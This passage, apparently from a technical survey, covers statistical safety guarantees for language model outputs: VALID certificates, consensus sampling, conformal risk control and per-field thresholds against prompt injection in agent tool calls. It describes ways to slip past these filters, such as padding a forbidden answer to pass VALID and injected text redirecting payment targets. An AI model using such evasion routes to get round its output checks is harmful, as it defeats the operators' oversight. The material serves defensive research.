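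With T = 1, the bound for an off-topic answer of N tokens in this example is (4 × 0.01)^N, which is about 10^−14 for 10 tokens but 4% for a single token. The certificate is therefore much stronger for long forbidden answers than for short ones.

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on three subjects.

| Subject | General model | Guide's size |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters |
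| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million parameters |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters |

When the allowance was set so that the scheme wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the certified ceiling on probability was below 10^−10 for 95% of off-topic test texts on each subject. In the medical test, the ceiling for an off-topic answer was typically 24 orders of magnitude below the general model's probability of giving that answer to an ordinary prompt.

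These are typical cases, but a domain certificate has to cover the worst text in the test set. In the medical test, a certificate of 10^−5 meant rejecting about 15% of on-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

| Certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

A question counted as correct here if the general model chose the right option and the dataset's own long answer passed VALID's test, so the scores don't measure how often VALID would accept the general model's own explanations. The busy service in Emde and colleagues' earlier example needs a certificate of about 10^−9, so its loss would probably be closer to the last row's than to the middle row's. At 10 requests a second, a certificate of 10^−5 would allow a particular forbidden answer about 3,000 times a year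 if every request came from an attacker who reached the limit.

The domain certificate covers only the forbidden texts that someone tested. The theorem also bounds any other answer, but that bound may be much higher, and an attacker can look for answers where it is. Emde and colleagues discuss one approach, in which the attacker asks the general model to repeat text that is likely under the guide before answering the forbidden question.

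Padding could get a forbidden passage past VALID because the allowance is set per token but applied to the whole answer. In one medical test, the allowance that best separated on-topic from off-topic texts was 5.35 bits per token. Suppose a forbidden passage of 50 tokens has a probability of 2^−50 under the general model and 2^−750 under the guide. The gap is 700 bits and the allowance is only about 268, so VALID rejects the passage. If the passage follows 100 tokens to which both models assign a probability of almost 1, such as a phrase repeated many times, the gap stays near 700 bits but the allowance rises to about 802, and VALID accepts. The theorem still holds, but its ceiling for the longer answer is greater than 1. Emde and colleagues expect the attack to be hard because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and the guide has never learned the forbidden material. The second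 reason is weaker if padding can make up for the guide's low probability.

The guide's limited knowledge doesn't protect against harm within its subject either. Emde and colleagues write that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a wrong dose could pass as easily as the right one. The guide also evaluates each answer without seeing the question. In their example, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns but a terrible one about showering. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer, which would help the guide detect the problem.

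Harm can also enter the reference through the guide's training data. Emde and colleagues trained the medical guide partly on the general model's answers to medical questions. This makes the guide more likely to accept the general model's style, but the guide could also learn any hidden fault that appeared in those answers.

### Unknown safe models and shared mistakes

The guides and half-models above are safe because certain data was withheld from them. The s safest models in a consensus panel have no such safeguard, so the operator has to hope that when one model fails on a prompt, enough of the others remain safe on it.

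If failures were independent, a few fairly good models would be enough. For example, if each of four models failed independently on 10% of prompts, at least three would fail together on only 0.37% of prompts, so s = 2 would nearly always be a safe setting. But models trained on similar data may fail on the same prompts, which would make joint failures much more common.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors are correlated on questions with known answers, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that two models always fail together. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, and each model answered without seeing the others' work. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. Choosing models from different companies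 therefore reduced the correlation only a little more than choosing different models from the same company.

Liu also gives a formula for joint errors when questions vary in difficulty. For four models with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.47, it implies that at least three fail on about 6% of questions, compared with 0.37% if their errors were independent. All four fail on 2.7%, compared with 0.01%. Adding a fifth model makes the chance that they all fail only about 20% lower, whereas with independent errors it would be 90% lower.

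Models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, and requiring unanimity would filter those out. How well this works depends on the subject. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Unanimity is the strictest possible agreement threshold, so this panel could not exceed these accuracies by abstaining more often.

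| Test | Questions | Panel accuracy | All four agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The GPQA result is based on very few questions. The figures imply that the panel was unanimous on about 26 questions and wrong on 6 of them, so its true accuracy when unanimous could plausibly be from 58% to 89%. The MMLU-Pro result is more certain because it is based on about 480 unanimous answers, of which 143 were wrong.

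The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro looks low for such strong models. A fault in the prompts or in the program that extracted their answers could have caused this, and would also have made shared errors look more common than they are. But Liu inspected the unanimous errors on GPQA and found real shared habits. In one case, the models reported a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

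Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found a similar problem within a single model. Their medical system took eight samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and looked up evidence if the samples disagreed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight samples immediately agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

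These results apply most directly to consensus among copies of one model, such as one model run with several different system instructions, because the copies can all make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tried to distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones by looking for evidence against the shared answer and having the samples revised in light of it. This changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. So outside evidence can reveal some errors that agreement hides, though most wrong answers didn't change. This check wouldn't help with a hidden message in a picture, because there is no counter-evidence to look up.

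### From wrong answers to harmful ones

Some factual errors are harmful in themselves. If several models recommend the same wrong dose, the reference risk for that question is high, and consensus sampling can return the wrong dose most of the time without violating its bound. The two studies are direct evidence that a panel may contain too few safe models to prevent harmful errors of this kind.

Correlated errors on science questions are weaker evidence about sabotage. Models can share a factual mistake because they learned from the same textbooks and websites, but they have no similar reason to share a backdoor that an attacker put in one of them, or a message hidden with a secret key. These failures could be much less correlated, unless an attacker reached several models through a common source of training data.

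A model gets a science question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. In harmful compliance, the failure is that the model doesn't refuse, and it usually needs both knowledge and good reasoning to help with the request. Two models could therefore share many factual errors but refuse quite different requests, or share few errors but refuse similar requests. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so failures to refuse can also coincide, but we can't infer how often from Liu's correlation of 0.47.

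Two models with the same misconception give the same letter in a multiple-choice test, but in a long answer they would probably word it differently. Consensus sampling compares complete texts, so it might abstain where Liu's panel was unanimous. Abstaining lowers the risk for the user, but it doesn't make the reference safer, because the reference's risk includes every wording of the harmful answer.

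Neither study measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, which is the quantity in the bound. The average rate over many prompts can be low even if every model fails on some of them. A more relevant experiment would give several models the same set of dangerous prompts and estimate p(U) for each model on each prompt, as Angell and colleagues did with 10,000 draws per request. The reference risk for each prompt would be the average of its s lowest estimates. Someone would have to label the harmful answers, so the experiment couldn't measure the risk of harms that nobody can recognize.

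## Thresholds calibrated on labelled examples

A relative bound needs a reference that is safe on every prompt, and the operator usually has to assume it is safe. If people can recognise the harm, the operator can instead use conformal risk control, which calibrates a threshold on answers that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

### Choosing the threshold

The scheme returns only answers whose risk score is below the threshold. The loss is 1 if the scheme returns a harmful answer and 0 if it returns a harmless one or abstains. Lowering the threshold can only withhold more answers, so it can't raise the loss on any example. The loss also has a known maximum of 1.

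With n labelled examples and a target level α, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the loosest threshold for which

(n × mean loss on the examples + maximum loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule adds the maximum loss because it treats the next case, which nobody has seen yet, as having the worst possible outcome.

With n = 500 and α = 0.05, the rule is (errors + 1) / 501 ≤ 0.05, where an error is a harmful answer that gets past the threshold. This allows at most 24 errors. The operator can start from the strictest threshold and loosen it until a 25th harmful answer would get through. If even the strictest threshold fails the test, the scheme still uses it, which here means always abstaining.

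### Why the average risk stays below the target

With 19 labelled examples and a target of 10%, the rule allows one error. If the harmful answers among the 19 are ranked by score, from most to least innocent-looking, the threshold is the second answer's score, so only the first gets through.

When a 20th case arrives, the scheme returns a harmful answer only if that answer scores below the threshold. The answer would then be one of the two lowest-scoring harmful answers among all 20 cases. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the 20, the chance of this is at most 2 in 20, or 10%.

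That "if" assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. This holds when the cases are independent draws from the same stream of requests. The general proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that we already knew the new case's losses and chose the loosest threshold at which the mean loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Call this the ideal threshold.
2. The real rule assumes the maximum loss for the new case, so the real threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one.
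3. A stricter threshold never raises a loss. The new case's loss at the real threshold is therefore at most its loss at the ideal threshold.
4. The ideal threshold depends on the n + 1 cases as a group, whatever their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the group's mean loss, which is at most α.

Only step 4 uses exchangeability. Step 3 needs a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. Without this property, the risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum whatever the target, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show by constructing such a loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the two parts of the proof, so that other methods with a suitable kind of stability can replace step 3.

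The bound is also tight. If the scores vary continuously and the model doesn't already meet the target unaided, the average risk is at least α − 2 / (n + 1) for a maximum loss of 1. With 500 examples and a 5% target, the average risk lies between 4.6% and 5%. An operator who sets a calibrated target of 5% should therefore expect an average risk of about 5%, whereas consensus sampling often has a true risk far below its bound.

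### From an average to a stated confidence

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases. An operator, however, normally has only one calibration set. In the example with 500 labelled cases and 24 errors, the true risk across calibration sets has a mean of 4.99% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. About 47% of calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true risk above 5%.

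*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for the stricter kind of control, which keeps the risk at or below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The simplest version works as follows.

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest.
2. For each one, suppose that its true risk is above α, and calculate an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few errors if that were so. This is the p-value.
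3. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the threshold and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the loosest certified threshold. If the first candidate fails, the method certifies nothing.

The fixed order matters because searching through 100 thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by chance. With a fixed order, the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list, which has probability at most δ.

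With 500 examples, α = 5% and δ = 10%, an exact binomial test allows at most 18 errors instead of 24. If the true risk were 5%, about 9% of calibration sets would have 18 or fewer errors, and about 13% would have 19 or fewer.

Learn then Test also works for losses that sometimes rise as the threshold tightens, such as the error rate among returned answers. If a scheme returns ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10%. A stricter threshold that withholds two of the right answers raises it to one in eight, or 12.5%. However, the method requires independent examples from a single distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

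### Rare harms need many examples

Even if no harmful answer gets through, conformal risk control requires 1 / (n + 1) to be at most the target risk α, where n is the number of labelled examples. A target of 0.0001 therefore needs at least 9,999 examples. Learn then Test needs more than twice as many for 90% confidence.

| Target | Examples needed for control on average | Examples needed for 90% confidence |
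|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 23,025 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 2.3 million |

At one minute per label, the 9,999 examples take about 167 hours. A million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

At the minimum size, a single example can determine the threshold. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is harmful. About ten of the 9,999 examples are then harmful, and the threshold must be low enough to block even the one that looks least harmful. The risk averaged over calibration sets meets the target, but the true risk is above 0.01% for about 37% of those sets. If harm is so rare that the examples contain none, the threshold stays at its loosest and the scheme returns every answer. In that case, the labels are evidence only that the model rarely gives harmful answers, which an ordinary test would also have shown.

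The operator can use fewer labels by calibrating only on harmful answers and limiting the share that gets through. With 999 harmful examples and a 1% target, the rule allows nine to pass. If 1% of the answers in use are harmful, the overall risk is at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, with a tenth of the labels. However, this requires a reliable estimate of how often harmful answers occur in use. The collected examples must also resemble those answers, which is doubtful if they came from people trying to provoke the model.

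### Calibrating how many answers to draw

So far the scheme draws one answer and decides whether to return it. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) also calibrates the number of draws. It answers open-ended questions with a set of candidates, since a model may need several attempts to find a correct answer. An answer counts as admissible if it is close enough to a known correct one.

1. For each calibration question, draw answers up to a fixed maximum and mark the admissible ones.
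2. For each possible number of draws s, count the questions with no admissible answer among the first s. From this count, calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Use the smallest s for which the limit is at most α. If even the maximum number of draws is too few, SAFER abstains.
4. Take the calibration questions that had an admissible answer within s draws. Use conformal risk control to set a filter that removes doubtful answers, so that on average at most a share β of such questions lose every admissible answer.

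The first stage fails with probability at most α, and the second fails with probability at most β if the first succeeded. The final set therefore contains no admissible answer with probability at most α + (1 − α)β. When α and β are both 5%, this bound is 9.75%. On the TriviaQA dataset, the five models tested at this setting had average failure rates of 7.7% to 8.9%.

Both stages control the chance of leaving out every right answer, but not how many wrong answers the user sees. A set with one right answer and nineteen dangerous ones counts as a success. Stricter targets can let through more wrong answers, because SAFER meets them by drawing more answers and filtering out fewer. To limit harm, an operator would need a loss that counts the harmful answers in the set.

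The paper states the combined bound with confidence 1 − δ, but only the first stage's guarantee holds with that confidence. The filter's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the combined failure rate could exceed the bound for more than a fraction δ of them. In one TriviaQA test with a bound of 43%, OpenChat-3.5 had a failure rate of 42.25% ± 2.14 points. The second number appears to be a standard deviation over repeated runs. If so, quite a few runs exceeded the bound, although noise from the test questions accounts for some of the scatter.

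### Sampling among the answers that pass

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) controls a more directly harmful error, returning an answer that contains a false claim. Earlier methods delete doubtful claims after the model has finished its answer, which can remove steps that a mathematical argument needs. This method keeps answers whole and changes how often the sampler returns each one.

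1. Draw 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Have another model rate its confidence in each claim, assuming that the earlier claims are true. Multiply these ratings to get a score for the whole answer.
3. Discard the answers that score below the threshold.
4. Choose at random among the rest, with abstention as an extra option. Abstention starts with a weight of 10%, and each of the 20 answers starts with 4.5%.

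The "posterior" in the title is the model's output distribution restricted to answers that pass the threshold. If four answers pass, their weights add up to 18% and abstention has its 10%, so the scheme abstains with probability 10 / 28, or 36%, and returns each of the four answers with probability 16%. If none pass, it always abstains.

Suppose one of those four answers contains a false claim, so the expected loss is 16%. A slightly stricter threshold might discard one of the three good answers. The scheme would then return the bad one with probability 4.5 / 23.5, or 19%, so the stricter threshold would raise the expected loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) has the same problem when it calibrates a distribution of actions.

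Emmenegger and colleagues solve this with a technique from Angelopoulos and colleagues. They replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss can't rise as the threshold tightens and is never below the real loss, so the usual rule gives a valid bound. This can make the scheme too cautious if the real loss goes up and down a lot, but the effect was small in their experiments.

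The theorem guarantees that the loss, averaged over the calibration data, the new prompt and the answers drawn for it, is at most α. It applies if the operator draws a fresh batch of answers for the new prompt and chooses among them by the steps above. For a sampler that targets the model's full restricted distribution instead, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of answers per prompt grows.

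Labelling more answers per prompt doesn't reduce the number of prompts required. One test on mathematics problems used 450 calibration prompts with 20 labelled answers each, and those 9,000 labels can't support a target below 1/451, or about 0.22%.

The tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 500 mathematics problems and 682 requests for biographies. Average risk stayed within the target. On the mathematics problems, when the target required at least 60% of answers to be free of false claims, the new method left far fewer solutions incomplete than deleting claims did. On the biographies, a judge model preferred heavily edited answers to refusals. The biographies that the new method returned were slightly less likely to be entirely correct than those left after deletion. The theorem permits this because abstention counts as zero loss.

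### How much a scheme has to abstain

A limit on the error rate among returned answers is more useful to the people who read them, but it can require a lot of abstention. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a study by a single independent researcher, gives a simple way to calculate the minimum abstention rate. Let μ be the base risk, the mean loss if the scheme answered every request, and let a be the abstention rate.

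1. The scheme returns a share 1 − a of the answers. If it meets the target, they contribute at most α(1 − a) to the base risk.
2. The withheld answers contribute at most a, since no loss is greater than 1.
3. So μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which rearranges to a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

The study's example is Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with a base risk of 24% when marking names in news text. To meet a 10% target, it has to abstain on at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of the texts. Over 1,000 texts, its losses add up to 240. If the scheme withholds 156 texts and the model got every one of them completely wrong, the losses on the other 844 add up to 84, an average of just under 10%.

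Only a perfect score could pick out those 156 texts. With a useless score, the scheme withholds good and bad answers at the same rate, so the error rate among the answers it returns stays at 24% however often it abstains. If the target instead limits errors as a share of all requests, as in ordinary conformal risk control, the minimum share withheld is slightly lower, at μ − α, which is 14% here.

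For rare harms, the minimum abstention rate is hardly a constraint. A model with a base risk of 1% must abstain at least 0.9% of the time to meet a target of 0.1%. The main obstacles are the quality of the score and the number of labelled examples.

### What one study could certify

The same study tried to certify thresholds for six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were marking names, extracting data as JSON, answering questions and choosing among options. The study covered 716 configurations, each combining a model, one of eight datasets, one of up to six scores and a target from 5% to 20%. Despite the study's title, its procedure is a form of Learn then Test that limits the error rate among returned answers with 90% confidence.

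It compared three statistical tests. The Hoeffding test uses only the mean loss and the number of examples, and the Bernstein test also uses how much the losses vary. The third test is a running bet that the error rate is below the target, and it certifies a threshold if the stake grows tenfold.

| Configurations | Number | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses vary little | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
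| Losses vary more | 628 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| All | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Even the best test certified only 11.2% of configurations, and using a better test helped much less than having a model that was already accurate. The successes in the first row presumably come mostly from JSON extraction, where the average base risk was 3%. According to the study, this dataset uses templates, which may make it unusually easy. On the other datasets, the average base risk was between 33% and 80%, so the floor alone required heavy abstention.

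None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on the study's test data. In a repeat of the experiment with five random splits, the betting test failed in one of 409 certified cases, well below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The calibration and test examples in these experiments came from the same dataset.

### When use differs from the calibration data

Exchangeability fails if people start asking different questions or attackers search for prompts that get past the filter. Suppose 10% of requests after deployment are of a kind missing from the calibration set. The threshold keeps the average risk on the other 90% at or below 5%, but every answer to the new kind of request could be harmful. The overall risk could then reach 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

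If the operator knows how the mix of prompts has changed, weighting the calibration examples to match can restore the guarantee. Medical prompts might make up 10% of 500 calibration examples but 40% of prompts in use. Each medical example then gets a weight of 4 and every other example a weight of two thirds. For a new medical prompt, the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues becomes (weighted errors + 4) / 504 ≤ 0.05, which allows five errors on medical prompts or 31 on other prompts. This works only if the calibration set contains every kind of prompt in use and the risk on a given prompt hasn't changed.

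If the operator can list the changes an attacker might make to a prompt, they can also repair the guarantee by counting an example as an error whenever any of those changes gets a harmful answer through. The guarantee then covers the worst change on the list, but not attacks missing from it.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another without any correction, for example from news to social media or from trivia questions to Google searches. The error rate among returned answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the scheme returned almost no answers.

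These failures can't all be due to the change of dataset. The base risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target required abstaining on at least 33% to 82% of requests, depending on the dataset. Even on the original datasets, almost no threshold could be certified at 10%. The experiment shows that a threshold chosen on one dataset can be badly wrong on another, but it doesn't show how often a properly certified threshold would fail.

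### Updating the threshold during use

An operator who learns which returned answers were harmful can keep adjusting the threshold. A common method tightens it by γ(1 − α) after each harmful answer and loosens it by γα after each request that doesn't receive one, where γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 10%, tightening once offsets loosening nine times. As long as the threshold stays within its range, the long-run share of requests that receive a harmful answer must approach 10%. If γ = 0.01 and scores run from 0 to 1, the share is within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 requests.

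The study tried updates of this kind on the same 16 transfers, and they again missed the target in 14 of them, at all seven step sizes tested. One reason is that the updates control harmful answers as a share of all requests, so the error rate among returned answers can be far above 10%. The abstention floor also applies to any update rule, so meeting the target would have required withholding answers to at least about a third of requests.

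An error in the method may have contributed. In this study a higher score means a more reliable answer, and the scheme returns answers that score above the threshold. The printed formula lowers the threshold when the error rate is too high, so the scheme answers more often when it should answer less. Some results are consistent with this mistake. After one shift from news to social media, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on only 1% of requests and got 53% wrong.

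Updating the threshold can help if conditions change gradually and some threshold still meets the target. The study reports that, on data split by date or source order, fixed thresholds failed in 15 of 25 tests and updated thresholds in one of 25. As more difficult examples were gradually added, failures rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with updated ones. These figures, from the study's original run, are hard to reconcile with the printed formula, so that run may have used a different rule.

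The study proves that a method that learns only about the answers it returns cannot guarantee the error rate among them under arbitrary change, because it has no evidence about a new kind of prompt until it has returned an answer to one. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, and it returned 65% to 97% of answers on data where the target was achievable. For harmful content, this approach would require somebody to label every answer the filter stops.

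Online updates are least suited to rare and serious harms, because the threshold tightens only after harm has occurred. With a target of 0.01%, the threshold then returns to its previous value only after 9,999 requests without a harmful answer.

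## Average risk, risk on one prompt, and the judge of harm

Suppose an operator calibrates a chatbot's threshold to a target of 1% average risk. The risk is 0.1% on 99% of prompts and 80% on the other 1%. The average is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 80%, or about 0.9%, so the threshold meets the target. A user who sends only these high-risk prompts still gets a harmful answer 80% of the time.

The 0.9% also counts only answers labelled harmful. The labels often come from another language model, which makes mistakes.

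### What an average rules out

An average limits how common high-risk prompts can be. If more than 1.25% of prompts had a risk of 80%, they alone would push the average above 1%. Colombo (2026) gives the general rule in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If the average error is at most α, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share δ of inputs can have an error rate above α/δ. A 1% average therefore allows 2% of prompts to have a 50% risk, or 10% of prompts to have a 10% risk.

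Colombo also gives a tighter bound for operators who know how much the risk varies between prompts. In the example, it would lower the bound from 1.25% to 1.0%, the true share. But the variation is hard to estimate. For a 1% target and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is so large that the estimated bound needs at least 170,000 evaluation prompts to be tighter than the version that uses no data.

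Reading the harmful answers may be more informative than counting them. In the example, the bad 1% of prompts produce 89% of the harmful answers. A calibration set of 500 prompts would contain about five of these prompts, which would produce about four of the set's four or five harmful answers. An operator who read those answers might well notice what the prompts had in common.

### Why no threshold can guarantee 1% on every prompt

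No useful method can solve this problem by guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% on each prompt separately if it uses only labelled examples and makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed. Vovk (2012) proves this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

The theorem concerns methods that predict a set of possible labels and make an error if the true label isn't in the set. Suppose such a method guarantees 95% accuracy for every individual input. For any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, the method must then include each possible label with probability at least 95%. With ten possible labels, the set contains at least 9.5 labels on average. When the method predicts a number instead, its intervals have infinite expected length.

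For a scheme that can abstain, the equivalent of listing every label is to abstain almost always. The argument carries over as follows.

1. Take a prompt x that makes up one in a billion requests. With 1,000 calibration examples, the chance that x is among them is at most one in a million.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that every answer to x is harmful. Unless x is in the calibration set, the data are the same in both worlds, so the scheme treats x the same way.
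3. In the second world, returning any answer to x does harm. To keep the risk on x at 1%, the scheme can answer at most 1% of the time.
4. In our world, then, it can answer x at most 1.0001% of the time, even if every answer to x is harmless.

This applies to every rare prompt, and most prompts that people type are rare. Estimating the risk instead of bounding it doesn't help either. The risk on a prompt is an average outcome at a single input, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating such averages.

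One way to bound the risk on a single prompt is to assume that similar inputs have similar risks. This may be reasonable for blood pressure, but it is doubtful for language models, where Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can raise the risk enormously. Another way is to test the prompt itself. Vovk's theorem does not apply to inputs that recur, because a method can then rely on earlier examples of the same input. A service with 200 fixed questions could label 299 answers to each. If none of the 299 answers to a question is harmful, the risk on that question is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes about 60,000 labels and does not work for free-text prompts.

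### Guarantees for groups of prompts

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for a guarantee between an average one and an individual one. In their example, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They ask for a guarantee that holds for every group above a minimum size, without naming the groups in advance.

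A crude way to guarantee low risk within groups of prompts is to tighten the limit on average risk. If the average risk is at most 0.01%, no group that makes up at least 1% of prompts can have a risk above 1%. That limit is 100 times stricter than a 1% limit on average risk, so it needs about 100 times as many labelled examples. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to cover all such groups.

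A guarantee for each group is much easier to get if the groups are named beforehand. Vovk describes a method that calibrates a separate threshold on examples from each category, so that the guarantee holds within every category. His motivating example is a predictor with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, which would give both groups reason to object to the 5% figure.

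Suppose the bad prompts in the earlier example are all questions about explosives, and the operator can recognise them before answering. A separate threshold for these questions needs at least 99 labelled examples to meet a 1% target. Random sampling would take about 9,900 prompts to find that many, so the operator should collect them deliberately. The operator also has to define the groups before looking at the calibration labels, because otherwise they could easily draw the boundaries around cases that happened to go well.

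Barber and colleagues also study intermediate guarantees for a restricted collection of groups, such as patients who resemble each other. The more complex the collection, the more cautious the predictions have to be.

Every group guarantee still limits only the average risk within the group. A 1% limit for questions about explosives allows an 80% risk on 1.25% of those questions, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

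### Dangerous fields in a tool call

The same dilution can happen inside a single action. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "send an email" with separate fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Text from an invoice may properly influence the wording of a reply, but it shouldn't change the account that receives the payment.

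*CORA*, the safety layer for phone agents, calibrates its threshold on whole actions. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, argue that this can hide which field causes the harm. They sort fields into roles, including targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content. About 12% of the fields in their tests were targets, so if attackers corrupt 1% of all fields, all of them targets, about 8% of targets are corrupted.

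A controller that measures only the average can't distinguish this case from one in which all the corrupted fields are harmless content. To guarantee at most 1% risk for targets, it has to hold the average to 0.12% in both cases, which reduces the number of completed tasks even when no target was in danger.

Rahman and colleagues calibrate each role separately.

1. Score each field by how much more closely its value resembles the untrusted text than the user's own request.
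2. For each role, collect example fields and label those that an attack changed against the user's wishes.
3. Apply conformal risk control to each role's examples, with a separate target for each role.
4. In use, let a field through if it scores no higher than its role's threshold. Otherwise restore a trusted value if there is one, or stop and ask.

Credentials were too rare for this. A 1% target needs 99 credential fields in the calibration set, but no set contained more than 22, and some contained none. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee is again an average, so if credentials made up 5% of the pool, attackers could corrupt 20% of them without exceeding a 1% limit. In the tests, no corrupted credential got through.

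The tests replayed recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks with injected attacks. For comparison, they included a fixed threshold modelled on PACT, an earlier defence that traces where each field's value came from.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring flagged fields |
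|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold, calibrated on the average | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed threshold modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Calibrated threshold for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Calibrating by role stopped every attack but interfered with almost a third of harmless fields. The comparison with the single calibrated threshold is also uneven, because that threshold had a 10% limit while the role-specific limits were 1% or 2%. In a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues tuned several kinds of single threshold to a 1% limit for targets. These either exceeded the limit, with up to 21.2% of targets corrupted, or left task completion as low as 0.4% on one model. With a threshold for each role, at most 0.3% of targets were corrupted, and the models completed 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks.

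The dilution is clearest on InjecAgent, a second benchmark of injection attacks. With GPT-4o-mini and a 10% target for the average, the single threshold let through only 2.9% of fields in corrupted form, but these included every target field under attack. The role-specific thresholds let none through.

The role-specific thresholds may have been stricter than necessary. With a 2% limit and the 145 to 531 target fields available per model, the theory predicts that at least 0.6% of targets will be corrupted on average, if scores vary continuously and the model would otherwise exceed the limit. The observed rates were 0.3% or lower. Ties between scores could explain both these low rates and some of the lost tasks.

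Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the roles, not from the conformal rule. On eight attack-model combinations that weren't used for calibration, both the fixed and the calibrated thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% limit every time.

Even within a role, the limit is also an average over all target fields, whether or not they are attacked. In the AgentDojo tests, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. If attackers reached only 0.5% of target fields in ordinary use, a threshold calibrated on ordinary traffic could meet a 1% limit while every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues address this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed however common attacks are. This still requires the collected attacks to resemble future ones, and it covers only field values, so an agent could call the wrong tool without breaching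 the limit.

### Bounds that hold for each prompt

Consensus sampling and VALID have bounds for every fixed prompt. Both methods compare probabilities on the prompt at hand and assume a reference that is safe on that prompt. Vovk's theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't use labelled examples to find out where harm lies.

If the assumption is true, it protects even a user who sends only the bad prompts from the opening example. But labelled examples can't show that it holds for every possible prompt, for the same reason they can't support a per-prompt threshold. The operator has to argue for the reference on other grounds, such as what data its developers left out.

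### When the judge makes mistakes

If a classifier or language model judges which answers are harmful, calibration controls the share of requests that receive an answer the judge labels harmful. Call this share L, and let h be the share that receive an answer that is actually harmful. If the judge misses a fraction m of the harmful answers returned and never flags a harmless one, then L = (1 − m) × h, so h = L / (1 − m).

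| Harmful answers the judge misses | True risk when labelled risk is 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |

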